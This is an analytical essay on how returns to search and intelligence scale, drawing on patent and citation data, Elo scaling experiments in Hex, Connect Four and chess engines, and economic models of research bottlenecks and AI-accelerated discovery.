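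The weak point is the assumption that researchers can learn the quality of all those recipes, a capacity Weitzman thought would run short. Charles Jones answers that people can discard most combinations at a glance, quoting the economist George Akerlof's remark that most of them are "like chicken ice cream". He also points to chess grandmasters, who often find the best move without searching billions of lines. But grandmasters lose to the programs that do search them, so some of the lines they discard must have been worth a closer look. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) see AI mainly as a tool for improving this search over combinations. They see larger returns in biology, which has plenty of data, than in physics, which has few anomalies to explain.

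*Innovation through Recombination* (Teng, 2025) measures how common recombination is by breaking drug molecules into standard chemical groups. Of the new anti-allergic drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79% combined groups that earlier drugs had used, and 13% introduced a new group. The share with new groups has been falling, although among drugs that reached clinical trials, those with new groups were more valuable. This supports the idea that research works by combination. It gives less support to the idea that ingredients keep multiplying, but Charles Jones also counts finished ideas as ingredients, which a study of chemical groups can't capture.

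### What patents and citations say about the tail

Kortum's model predicts that the yearly number of patents stays constant while productivity grows steadily. In Charles Jones's model, the yearly number of patents instead rises with the number of ingredients that researchers add each year, because each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes and so produces an average of about 0.69 new records.

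Kortum had good reason to assume a constant flow, since American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. In 2019 they received 186,000, and the total including foreign inventors was 390,000. Charles Jones calculates that under Kortum's model the rise in patents would have made the economy grow eight times as fast, which didn't happen. Legal changes may have made patents easier to get, so he also used a count of "breakthrough" patents, which other researchers had identified from the novelty of their text and their influence on later patents. That count rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century but was fairly stable from 1950 to 1980. The evidence leans towards thin tails and many small ideas, but I wouldn't rely on it heavily, because the test treats every patent as a record drawn from an unchanging distribution.

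Studies that measure the tail directly tend to find it heavy. In *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2004) examined patent citations and several datasets on patent value, including Harvard's licence revenues. The distributions looked lognormal overall, but with fatter tails. The estimated Pareto exponent was between 3 and 5 for citations and about 0.7 for financial returns. Searching twice as long, and so doubling the draws, would raise the typical best result by 15% to 26% with exponents of 3 to 5, but would multiply it by about 2.7 with an exponent of 0.7.

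Other researchers disagree about the shape of the distribution. *Topology and Evolution of Technology Innovation Networks* reports no general agreement on whether patent citations follow a lognormal or a Pareto distribution. For citations of scientific papers, *Probability and expected frequency of breakthroughs* (2018) finds a lognormal even in the top 1%, *Predicting the long-term citation impact of recent publications* (2015) finds a Pareto tail, and *Runaway Events Dominate the Heavy Tail of Citation Distributions* (2012) finds that a few papers collect far more citations than either curve predicts. A lognormal and a Pareto curve can be nearly identical over most of the data and separate only at the last few points, but a forecast about researchers who search much further than people have depends on what lies beyond those points.

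A heavy tail in value, even if firmly established, wouldn't imply a heavy tail in technical progress. Researchers often find papers through the references of other papers, so a paper with many citations tends to attract more, and two equally good papers can end up with very different totals. Technical gains of similar size can also produce very unequal licence revenues, because a 1% reduction in costs is worth a thousand times as much in an industry a thousand times as large. Estimating how fast AI systems could improve their successors requires the distribution of technical gains, which neither citations nor revenues measure well.

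### Better draws instead of more draws

So far, a stronger searcher has meant one that takes more draws. A better researcher might instead make each draw better. In the simplest version, each draw is as good as the best of k ordinary ones. The best of n such draws has the same distribution as the best of nk ordinary draws, so improving the draws this way has the same effect as taking k times as many, in both games and research.

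Choosing better ideas and running more experiments stop being interchangeable when experiments are scarce. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a year, and for each one a researcher picks the best of ten ideas to test. The laboratory then does as well as one that runs 1,000 experiments on ideas picked at random. Its best result rises from 5.2 to 7.5 in the exponential case and from about 18 to 56 in the Pareto case. This skill is part of what AI researchers call research taste, the ability to choose and interpret experiments well. If experiments were nearly free, the laboratory could get the same gain by running ten times as many, and good taste would be worth little.

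Nobody can rank untested ideas perfectly, but ranking them more accurately can help more than considering more of them. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) modelled the search for new drugs as a series of tests that correlate more or less closely with success in patients. Over much of the range they studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 helped more than screening ten times as many candidates. For example, suppose candidates are normally distributed and a test has a correlation of 0.5 with their true quality. The candidate that scores best out of 1,000 then has an expected quality 1.62 standard deviations above average. Raising the correlation to 0.6 increases that to 1.94. Getting the same improvement from screening alone would require about 12,000 candidates.

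Between 1950 and 2010, the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold, even though chemists became able to make and test vastly more molecules. Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that researchers had used up the diseases for which good predictive tests existed, and that faster screening couldn't compensate for worse tests. If so, a forecast based on the number of draws would have been badly wrong. Better prediction also has limits. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, find that when AI ranks hypotheses more accurately, success is more likely and searches are shorter, but that these gains may not appear without a large investment in the capacity to test the hypotheses.

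The assumption that draws are independent is also doubtful, because researchers learn from their earlier attempts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared independent attempts with learning, using the same language model for both. In one test, the model made 25,600 independent attempts at a problem. In the other, it made the same number in 50 rounds, training on its results after each round and often starting from its better solutions. When the task was to speed up a program for a graphics chip, the best independent attempt ran in 5,390 microseconds, the best attempt with learning in 1,161, and the fastest human entry in 1,371. On the Erdős problem the difference was much smaller, 0.380906 without learning and 0.380876 with it. The training also used extra computing, and the comparison doesn't show how many more independent attempts would have closed the gap.

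Returns in the model could be much higher if the searcher learns from earlier batches. Suppose the searcher makes two batches of 1,000 exponential draws. If it keeps only the higher of the two best results, the expected value is 8.18. If the second batch builds on the first, so that the two best results add together, the expected value is 14.97. With a hundred batches, the expected values are 12.1 and about 749. Returns within each batch are still logarithmic, but when the results add, the total grows in proportion to the number of batches. This is the same difference between a logarithmic level and a logarithmic rate that separated Yudkowsky's fizzle from Felten's equation. The first version probably fits allergy drugs better, because a new drug mostly replaces an old one, and the second probably fits mathematics better, because every later proof can use a lemma once it is proved.

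## Experiments on where playing strength levels off

In the random-draw model, each doubling adds the same number of Elo points until the players begin to find a perfect strategy, and then the gain quickly disappears. Testing whether chess programs behave this way is hard because nobody has a perfect chess player to compare them with. Smaller games do have perfect players, so experiments can show where improvement stops and how playing strength changes as it nears that point.

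### Hex on boards small enough to solve

Andy Jones trained his Hex programs with DeepMind's AlphaZero method. A neural network suggests moves, a tree search improves on them by looking ahead, and the network learns from games that this stronger player plays against itself. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, ranging in size from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by having each pair trained on the same board size play 1,024 games, half from each side.

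Those games show which snapshots are stronger, but not how close any of them is to perfect play. To measure that, he played the best snapshots against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and set MoHex's rating to zero. They won about half their games, so they played perfectly or very close to it.

He then took the highest rating any network had reached at each amount of training compute. The resulting curve has the same shape on every board. It is flat at the level of random play, climbs by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, and goes flat again at perfect play. A smooth S-curve fits about as well as straight lines with corners, so the data don't show exactly how sharply the gains end. But over a long middle stretch, each tenfold increase brings the same gain, however close the ceiling is.

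The size of the board determines where that stretch ends. In the fitted curves, random play is about 240 points below perfect play on the 3×3 board and about 1,860 points below it on the 9×9 board. Each step in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, so the 9×9 board needs about 118,000 times as much as the 3×3. If the trend continued, the usual 11×11 board would need about 49 times as much as the 9×9.

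A single slope fits all seven boards, so knowing how fast ratings rise on one board is not enough to predict where they will level off. Andy Jones could predict the results on larger boards, including where ratings leveled off, from curves fitted to smaller ones. The error shrank exponentially as he added boards to the fit.

### Other small games

Neumann and Gros ran similar experiments on Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. Playing strength grew as training compute to the power 0.55 in both games, or 220 Elo points per tenfold increase, even though Pentago offers up to 288 moves per turn and Connect Four at most seven. In Connect Four, Elo ratings also rose linearly with the logarithm of network size until the networks were within ten Elo points of a perfect solver. The Pentago networks levelled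 off near the strength of a benchmark player that was close to perfect.

| Game | Elo gain per tenfold increase in training compute |
|---|---|
| Hex | 500 |
| Connect Four | 220 |
| Pentago | 220 |
| Oware | 150 |

These slopes are also a reason to take the random-draw model less seriously, since it predicts 400 points in every game. At the fitted slopes, a program with twice its opponent's compute should win about 70% of games in Hex, slightly more than the two thirds the model predicts, but only 59% in Connect Four. Neumann and Gros don't know why the slope is so much steeper for Hex, but they suggest that the games themselves or the design of the networks might explain the difference.

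In Oware, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds, ratings rose with network size at first, but the largest networks played worse than medium-sized ones. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found the same reversal in checkers. Oware networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the drop in that game didn't mark the ceiling. Larger networks probably got worse because players in both games keep removing pieces, so many games pass through the same few nearly empty boards. The largest Oware networks learned these easy endings very well and gradually forgot the openings, which matter much more. Without the networks trained with different settings, a researcher could easily have mistaken this training problem for a limit of the game.

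### Doubling the search in a chess engine

A program can also use computing power to look further ahead during the game. In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)* (2013), Laskos measured how much this improved the play of Houdini 3, then one of the strongest chess engines. He had it play against itself, with one side examining twice as many positions per move as the other.

| Positions per move | Gain in Elo | Draws | Decisive games won by the side with more search |
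|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 against 2,000 | 303 | 16% | 92% |
| 32,000 against 16,000 | 208 | 27% | 87% |
| 256,000 against 128,000 | 136 | 43% | 82% |
| 4,096,000 against 2,048,000 | 79 | 61% | 78% |
| 8,192,000 against 4,096,000 | 78 | 64% | 81% |

The value of a doubling fell by about three quarters, mostly because more games were drawn. At the largest sizes, the side with more search still won about four out of five of the games that weren't drawn. If perfect play leads to a draw, we would expect more draws as both sides make fewer serious mistakes. But two copies of one program also have the same blind spots, so neither exploits a mistake that both overlook.

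The gains may also have shrunk because Houdini judged positions the same way throughout the test, even if its play was still far from perfect. A chess engine usually can't search to the end of the game, so it uses an evaluator to estimate how good the last position in each line is. If the evaluator misjudges an important kind of position, a larger search can waste most of its effort on lines that a better evaluator would have dismissed at once.

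In the Hex experiment, Andy Jones also tested fixed networks with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. Each network's rating followed an S-curve as its tree grew, and the weaker networks levelled off far below perfect play. Cscuile (2018), in *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling ID 10480*, reported a similar result for Leela, a chess program modelled on AlphaZero. Above 400,000 positions per move, one of Leela's networks gained only one to seven rating points each time the number of positions doubled. Cscuile declared that Leela had reached its limit, but a reader asked why, in that case, it was still playing badly in a computer championship.

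Houdini's results could therefore reflect either a nearby ceiling on playing strength or a fixed evaluator, and self-play alone can't show which. Over decades, programmers improved the evaluator as well as the search, which helps explain why the historical gains in chess programs' strength look closer to a straight line than the gains in this test.

### Estimates of the chess ceiling

Laskos then estimated the rating of a perfect engine. He fitted a curve to the gains, summed the gains it predicted for every further doubling, to infinity, and added the total to Houdini's rating of 3170 on a list kept by CCRL, a group of volunteers who test chess engines. His first estimate was 4877, which fell to 4870 when he included the last row of the table.

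Nearly all of the estimate comes from doublings that nobody has tested. He had data for twelve doublings, but his formula places half of the 1,700 points beyond the 54th and the last 100 beyond roughly the 2,000th. By then Houdini would be examining more than 10^600 positions per move, although chess has fewer than 10^50 positions. So even a curve that fits twelve doublings of one program very well can be a poor estimate of the strength of perfect play.

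Other methods give quite different estimates. Another forum member summed a simpler formula for the same gains and got between 4541 and 4593, though Laskos replied that the formula wasn't accurate for very large searches. In *Elo Increase per Doubling*, Marcel quotes an estimate of 4209.7 that its author offered "just for fun". By 2017, Laskos expected doublings to stop helping another engine, Komodo, at around 3700 to 3800.

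In November 2020, Laskos wrote in *Doubling of time control* that he would no longer name a general rating limit for a perfect engine, because the rating depends on the openings, the opponents and how the rating formula treats draws.

### Felten's forecast eight years later

In a January 2018 post on the Princeton CITP blog, Felten forecast that chess programs had room for only a couple more years of progress at the historical rate. The forecast relied on research by Ken Regan, a computer scientist, whose analysis of error rates suggested that perfect play would have a rating of about 3600. Felten put Stockfish at around 3400 and AlphaZero at perhaps 3500.

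The best check is a list on which one tester has rated successive versions of the same engine under the same conditions. Computer Chess Index (2026) has done this for Stockfish. In its fastest games, each player starts with eight seconds and gains a little time with each move. In its slowest, each player starts with almost two and a half minutes and gains about a second per move.

| Stockfish version | Published | Rating in fastest games | Rating in slowest games |
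|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | February 2018 | 3083 | 3397 |
| 14.1 | October 2021 | 3448 | 3606 |
| 18 | January 2026 | 3553 | 3665 |

In the slowest games, Stockfish gained about 56 points a year until October 2021 and about 14 a year after that. Growth continued for longer than Felten expected and then slowed sharply, but it hasn't stopped. Over the whole period the engine gained 470 points in the fastest games and 268 in the slowest, as we would expect if an engine with more time to think has less left to gain. Version 12, released in 2020, introduced a neural-network evaluator and added 168 points in the fastest games. This shows that the engine still had a good deal to gain from a better evaluator, regardless of how much it would have gained by searching more with the old one.

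Stockfish's rating above 3600 on this list doesn't refute Regan's estimate, because ratings from different lists are not interchangeable. CCRL (2026) rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in May 2026, in fast games on eight processors. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 in a chess variant that shuffles the starting pieces, and at 3829 in another variant. These ratings come from games with different opponents, openings and hardware, and each list has its own zero point.

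Even the measured difference between two versions of Stockfish depends on the test. The Stockfish developers reported that version 18 gained up to 46 points over version 17. The gain was 27 points on Computer Chess Index and three on SCCT (2026), a hobbyist's list, with a draw rate of 73%. If most openings lead to a draw whichever engine is better, the engines' ratings will be close together. The developers reported another gain of up to 44 points for Stockfish 19, so progress has hardly slowed on their own tests.

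Felten was therefore right that ratings in ordinary games would grow more slowly, but these lists can't show how close the engines are to perfect play. A chess expert commenting under his post proposed a more direct test. Complete tables of perfect play exist for positions with seven pieces or fewer, so one could run the engines on those positions without the tables and count their mistakes. This would give a true error rate, but only for endings, and the rate might be higher in positions with more pieces.

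### How quickly programs pass human players

Even with logarithmic returns, a program can pass through the human range quickly, depending on how wide that range is and how fast the inputs grow. If computing power grows by a fixed percentage each year and each tenfold increase adds a fixed number of rating points, the rating rises in a straight line. The time to cross the human range is then its width divided by the yearly gain.

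Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, notes that chess programs took about four decades to progress from beating beginners to beating Kasparov, and that backgammon took about two decades. Thompson and colleagues find that chess programs gained 38 rating points a year on average, while Go programs gained 84. Each tenfold increase in computing produced almost the same gain in both games, but the computing that Go programs used grew by 95% a year, compared with 38% in chess. At these average rates of improvement, chess programs would take 53 years to gain 2,000 points, and Go programs would take 24.

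Go programs crossed the last part of the human range much faster. They were not yet superhuman when Grace wrote in January 2015. Later that year DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional without a handicap, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, reached 5,135 on the scale that Thompson and colleagues use, 1,335 points above the human champion. At the average slope, a gain that large would need about 270,000 times as much computing, so better methods must have contributed a lot. Computing explains only 49% of the variation in Go ratings in Thompson and colleagues' data.

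A single training run can be even faster. Andy Jones's method took a network from random play to almost perfect play on the 9×9 Hex board in a little under three hours on one graphics card. For most of that time, playing strength grew logarithmically with compute, but each tenfold increase in compute took little time.

Grace also suggests that chess may understate how much general intelligence gains from more hardware. Chess programs gained 30 to 60 points from each doubling of hardware, while she roughly estimates that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300. Her estimate relies on a correlation of about one third between brain size and intelligence, and extends it to a brain seven standard deviations larger than average, far outside the range of the people studied. She calls the steps problematic but suggestive, though the evidence may be weaker than that.

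A program can beat every human and still play well below the ceiling. In 2022, researchers trained programs to exploit KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. These attackers won nearly all their games by luring KataGo into a particular kind of blunder, although ordinary amateurs could beat them. A strong amateur then learned the trick and used it against KataGo too. KataGo was therefore still far from perfect in some positions, which couldn't be seen from its record against professionals. A single Elo number per player can't represent these results, because under Elo a player who usually beats KataGo should also beat the people KataGo beats.

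### Forecasts, proteins and oil wells

Thompson and colleagues also collected data on three uses of computing outside games, so their work partly tests whether logarithmic returns are special to games. They conclude that the pattern is not limited to games.

| Domain | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained by computing |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
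| Three-day temperature forecasts | Average error falls by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration at BP | Success rate rises by 43 percentage points | 85% |

The weather data are the strongest of the three additions. The US weather agency's average error for three-day forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Forecasters also know from experiments that more computing helps, since they can run the same model for longer and compare the results. But the trend can't last, because nine more tenfold increases in computing would bring the error to zero.

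The protein result depends on only five programs, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers reviewed included the amount of computing used. The five programs span a 100,000-fold range of computing and include both versions of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The second version scored about 92 out of 100. At 6.7 points per tenfold increase in computing, a little more than one further tenfold increase would bring the score to the maximum.

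The oil result is harder to trust. Thompson and colleagues set out to study four companies but had usable data only for BP. They also had to allow for easy wells running out, which they estimate lowered BP's success rate by 14 percentage points a year at any given level of computing. BP's computing grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. By these estimates, that growth should have raised the success rate by about 230 percentage points, while the loss of easy wells should have lowered it by about 290. It is difficult to measure two such large effects separately when they nearly cancel.

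The data also don't clearly favour a logarithm over a power law with a small exponent. When Thompson and colleagues fitted power laws, the curves fitted about as well as logarithms in most domains, with exponents from 0.02 to 0.11. With an exponent of 0.04, as in protein folding, ten times the computing raises the score by about 10%. Over the range of existing data, this looks much like a fixed gain for each tenfold increase, but a power law eventually grows faster than any logarithm. For chess and Go, the exponent means little because Elo has no natural zero.

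So returns that look logarithmic are common outside games, at least where people use large computers for a well-defined task and measure success on a scale that suits it. Weather forecasts and protein structures are useful to scientists, but these figures measure how accurate the tools are, not how many discoveries a better scientist would make with them.

### Why these results don't transfer directly to research

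The small games show that a slope measured far below the ceiling can hold almost until the ceiling. Slopes also differ more than threefold between games, and nobody has yet explained why, so even if research had a rating like Elo, there would be no good reason to expect its slope to match that of chess.

To tell whether a plateau is a game's ceiling, researchers need an outside reference. Hex had MoHex and Connect Four had a solver, but Leela's network and the large Oware networks levelled off for reasons other than the game's ceiling. There is no perfect researcher to compare people or machines with, and research has no series of smaller, solved versions like the Hex boards from 3×3 upwards. If AI researchers stopped improving on some measure, it could be hard to tell whether they had run out of discoveries or were limited by their training, their tools or the measure.

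Another limitation is that the experiments vary how much training a player gets, how large its network is or how many positions it searches, while the question about superhuman researchers is what happens when the person or system designing the player gets better. Andy Jones designed all his Hex programs, so his experiment can't show what a more capable designer would have achieved with the same graphics cards.

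## Limits on researchers that remain when discoveries are unlimited

In Andy Jones's Hex experiments, the same graphics card ran the player and the games it learned from, so a program could get more experience by playing more games. A medical researcher who wants to know whether a drug prolongs life has to find patients and wait. Even if there are unlimited things to discover, delays like this could stop a better researcher from discovering them much faster. Results from chess and Go would then overstate what superhuman ability can achieve in research.

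### Why chess may be unusually easy for machines

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think that machines beat people at chess mainly because people calculate slowly, and that most work doesn't require long, fast calculations. A slide in Narayanan's talk of the same name gives their thesis as "most tasks aren't like chess" and lists three kinds of limit on human ability: computational limits in chess, intrinsic limits in writing and limits of knowledge in medical research. Faster calculation helps directly only with computational limits.

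The essay describes an intrinsic limit called irreducible error, which remains because the outcome being predicted is partly random. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election, given everything anyone could find out. A forecaster who says 70% has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. For a forecaster who says 65%, it is 0.2125, so perfect judgement would reduce that forecaster's error by only about 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor think people are already close to such a limit in many areas. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

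Limits of knowledge that come from slow experiments only delay discoveries, whereas irreducible error sets a ceiling on performance. AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours because each game took very few resources and the rules determined who had won. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more places and collect better data, but this took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely expand each round of testing very far. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same problem wherever new knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, from drug trials to economic policy.

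In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, but they expect the pace of its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what AI can do. Their main argument is about how quickly society adopts AI, and they say it would hold even if research on AI methods sped up without limit. One could accept this and still expect superhuman researchers to discover far more than people would.

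### Whether people are near the limit

The main published reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. In 1980 an observer might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. Since then, the psychologist Philip Tetlock has identified "superforecasters" who do better, and teams and methods of combining forecasts have done better still. This history is a good reason to doubt any claim that the current record is the limit, but it is weaker evidence of how much improvement is still possible. The AI Futures Project concedes that in forecasting there may not be very much.

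*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who are using AI, so any improvement in AI also improves the human side. Garry Kasparov made a similar comparison in chess, arguing from 1998 until at least 2017 that a person working with a computer could beat the strongest computer alone. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the person had become useless by about 2013.

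The same reply cites protein folding, where accuracy had stalled at about 40% before AlphaFold reached about 90%, and theorem proving. Lack of speed was not what held people back in either field. The protein example is strong because the earlier 40% came from programs that experts had written, and so was the best that people could do with their tools. AlphaFold got much more out of existing data than anyone else had, but it still depended on laboratories, which had spent decades determining the structures it learned from.

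The AI Futures Project's argument about driving needs a similar qualification. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours, so the two decades that self-driving cars took can't be a general limit on how fast anything can learn. They reflect how much data those systems needed, which may well fall. This argument works well for skills that somebody already has, but less well for facts that nobody has yet observed, since even a researcher who needs very little data has to wait five years to find out who survives that long.

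### How much the data can tell

The economics writer Noah Smith discusses a more general version of the argument in an essay that Asia Times republished. If intelligence is the ability to extract information from data, even an infinitely capable mind can extract only what the data contain. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because a nearly spherical ball has little left to improve.

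A single dataset limits what any researcher can learn from it. Suppose 50 of the 100 patients in a trial recover. The standard error of the recovery rate is five percentage points, so no analysis of that result alone can reliably distinguish a true rate of 50% from one of 52%. Even a superhuman analyst would need 10,000 patients to reduce the standard error to half a percentage point.

In chaotic systems, small errors grow rapidly, so information is hard to obtain even when data are plentiful. If errors double every day, forecasting one more day with the same accuracy takes starting measurements twice as precise, and forecasting ten more days takes measurements about 1,000 times as precise. The returns to precision are logarithmic, like the returns in chess, but they would be the same for any forecaster. Even so, forecasts of the weather, which is chaotic, have become much more accurate as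 computing power has grown.

Whether these limits restrict superhuman researchers depends on how much of the available information people already extract. Smith himself has doubts, because linguists spent decades looking for simple laws behind human communication with little success, and then language models learned to write fluently without them. He suggests that other fields may contain regularities that machines could use even though they are too complex for people to grasp or explain. If so, Chollet would be wrong, because people would still be far from extracting all the available information.

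The argument also takes the data as given, but researchers choose what to measure. A well-chosen measurement can settle in an afternoon a question that would otherwise stay open for years.

### A model of choosing what to test

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models how a researcher chooses which hypothesis to test from a pool. A fraction r of the hypotheses in the pool are productive. The researcher picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. Every test takes the same time, whoever chose it.

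A test succeeds whenever the researcher picks the best hypothesis, which happens with probability β. The remaining picks are random and succeed with probability r. The overall success rate is therefore β + (1−β)r, and the ratio of two researchers' speeds is

[β₁ + (1−β₁)r] / [β₂ + (1−β₂)r].

For a researcher with a β of 0.9 and another with a β of 0.1, this gives:

| Share of hypotheses that are productive | Success rate at β = 0.9 | Success rate at β = 0.1 | Ratio of speeds |
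|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 95% | 55% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 91% | 19% | 4.8 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 14.5% | 6.2 |
| 1% | 90.1% | 10.9% | 8.3 |
| 0.1% | 90.01% | 10.09% | 8.9 |

Skill makes little difference when most ideas work, because even random picks usually succeed. It matters more as good ideas become rarer, but the ratio never exceeds β₁/β₂, which is 9 here.

Luuk also simulated searches in which some hypotheses could be tested only after others had been confirmed. A β of 0.1 represented a regular researcher and 0.9 a superintelligent one. Across six scenarios, the superintelligent researcher finished 1.8 to 8.9 times as fast as the regular one. The gain was smallest when most of the knowledge was already in place and the pool contained no added useless hypotheses. It was largest when there were nine useless hypotheses for every real one and each test was slow. Going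 from a β of 0.9 to perfect selection increased speed by a factor of only 1.02 to 1.12.

Progress can still be slow when the relative gain is large. The perfect selector needed 9.4 units of time to finish when each test took one unit, and 902 when each test took 100. Mandatory delays also shrink the gain. In the scenario with fast tests, Luuk made ten important hypotheses take 20 times as long to test, to represent steps that need authorisation. The regular researcher's time rose from 90 units to 146 and the superintelligent researcher's from 10.5 to 51.5, so the gain fell from 8.6 times to 2.8. The added delays made up most of the superintelligent researcher's total because it had wasted so little time before.

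### Where the model's limit comes from

The speed ratio is limited because skill is measured as a probability, β, which can't exceed 1, so nobody can be more than ten times as fast as a researcher with a β of 0.1. Better selection also can't speed up a researcher who already picks perfectly 90% of the time by much more than 11%. The simulations mostly reproduce this arithmetic. In the scenario with fast tests and no added delays, the perfect selector needed 9.4 tests. Dividing 9.4 by β gives 10.4 tests for a researcher with a β of 0.9 and 94 for one with a β of 0.1, and the simulated averages were 10.5 and 90.3.

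Nobody knows where the best human researchers lie on this scale. Perfect selection could make research up to ten times as fast if their β is 0.1, or up to 1,000 times as fast if it is 0.001. Luuk also ran the simulations with lower values. The superintelligent researcher was up to 55 times as fast as a researcher with a β of 0.009, and up to 82 times as fast as one with a β of 0.0009. Luuk labels these slower researchers "naive" and "random", but the labels aren't based on measurements of real researchers. Even a very good scientist might rarely choose the single best experiment available.

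The success rate may be a better guide to headroom than β, because we can sometimes observe it. A perfect selector succeeds in every experiment, so its advantage over another researcher is at most one divided by that researcher's success rate. If one experiment in ten works, avoiding all the failures makes research at most ten times as fast. This limit is useful where successes are about equally valuable, but it could be far too low where payoffs are heavy-tailed, because a better researcher might find much more valuable successes without succeeding more often.

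Luuk grants that the model leaves out abstraction, planning ahead and learning from one experiment about the next, but argues that a researcher at 0.9 is already so close to perfect that these abilities could add little. But the simulation used to show that 0.9 is close to perfect also leaves them out, so we can't use it to estimate how much they would add.

Learning across tests can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 components is causing a fault. An engineer who checks them one at a time needs about 500 tests on average, while another who can test half of the remaining components together needs about ten. With a million components, they need about 500,000 and 20. The speedup in this case grows with the number of components, whereas Luuk suggests that more informative experiments would help by a constant factor. Someone who already knew which component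 was faulty would do at least as well as either engineer, but the second engineer gets quite close to that without being any better at guessing.

The model assumes that more intelligent researchers can't make tests faster, which Luuk calls its strongest assumption. But they might invent better instruments or find a quick measurement that predicts the result of a slow one. Luuk answers that any new method must first be validated, which also takes tests, but accepts that later tests could then become much faster and that the simulation doesn't capture this.

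### When computing or experiments run short

Economists have a standard way to describe production that needs two inputs, the constant-elasticity production function. Applied to AI research, with K for computing power, L for the total cognitive work of the researchers and Y for the speed of progress, one version is

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The parameter ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. When it is negative, a shortage of either input limits progress. Suppose ρ is −0.4 and both inputs, computing and cognitive work, start at 1. Ten times as much cognitive work makes progress 2.4 times as fast, and 1,000 times as much makes it 4.9 times as fast. As cognitive work (L) grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero, and the speed of progress (Y) approaches (½)^(1/−0.4), or 5.7. No number of researchers could exceed that speed without more computing, even if they never ran out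 of discoveries.

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines this argument as an objection to the idea that AI could rapidly improve its own software without more hardware. The research group Epoch AI took a value of about −0.4 for ρ from a study of American manufacturing. Across the economic estimates that the post considers, the maximum speed ranges from twice the present speed when ρ is −1 to about 100 times the present speed when ρ is −0.15.

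That is a wide range, and the cap depends just as heavily on the formula's two weights of one half, which assume that a 1% increase in computing and a 1% increase in cognitive work are equally valuable today. At a ρ of −0.4, changing computing's weight to 90% lowers the cap from 5.7 to 1.3, while changing it to 10% raises the cap to 316.

A comment under the post shows how easy this is to get wrong, using an imagined world with today's computers but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks a tenth as fast as a normal one. Someone there who set both inputs to 1 in the same formula would conclude that no number of researchers could work more than about six times as fast as Bob. Real AI companies are clearly much faster than that. A defender of the formula could reply that Bob's world is short of researchers, so the weight on cognitive work should be much larger there. That is reasonable, but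 then anyone forecasting for our world must also establish how short of computing power we are now.

According to the post on compute bottlenecks, estimates of ρ often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, but the forecasts apply them to changes of many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers rather than better ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to make better use of whichever input is plentiful.

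### The marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in 2024 asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what other factors limit progress when intelligence is very high. He called this the "marginal returns to intelligence". Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, modeled this question by treating research as many tasks, some done by people and some by machines. In his model, how much AI speeds up research depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest.

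In his main example, the overall rate of progress is the harmonic mean of the rates at the separate tasks, as in a job done in stages, where the total time is the sum of the times for each stage. Machines account for a third of research spending, roughly the share of American research spending that doesn't go on labour. If machines became infinitely productive at everything they currently do, the third of the time spent on their tasks would disappear, making research 1.5 times as fast. The third of the budget that paid for them could then go to the remaining tasks, making research 1.5 times as fast again. The limit from improving the machines' tasks is therefore 2.25 times the original speed. If AI does only half of the machines' work, and telescopes, centrifuges and buildings do the rest, the limit from improving AI is 1.44 times.

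The limits rise steeply when AI also takes over tasks from people:

| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible increase in speed |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

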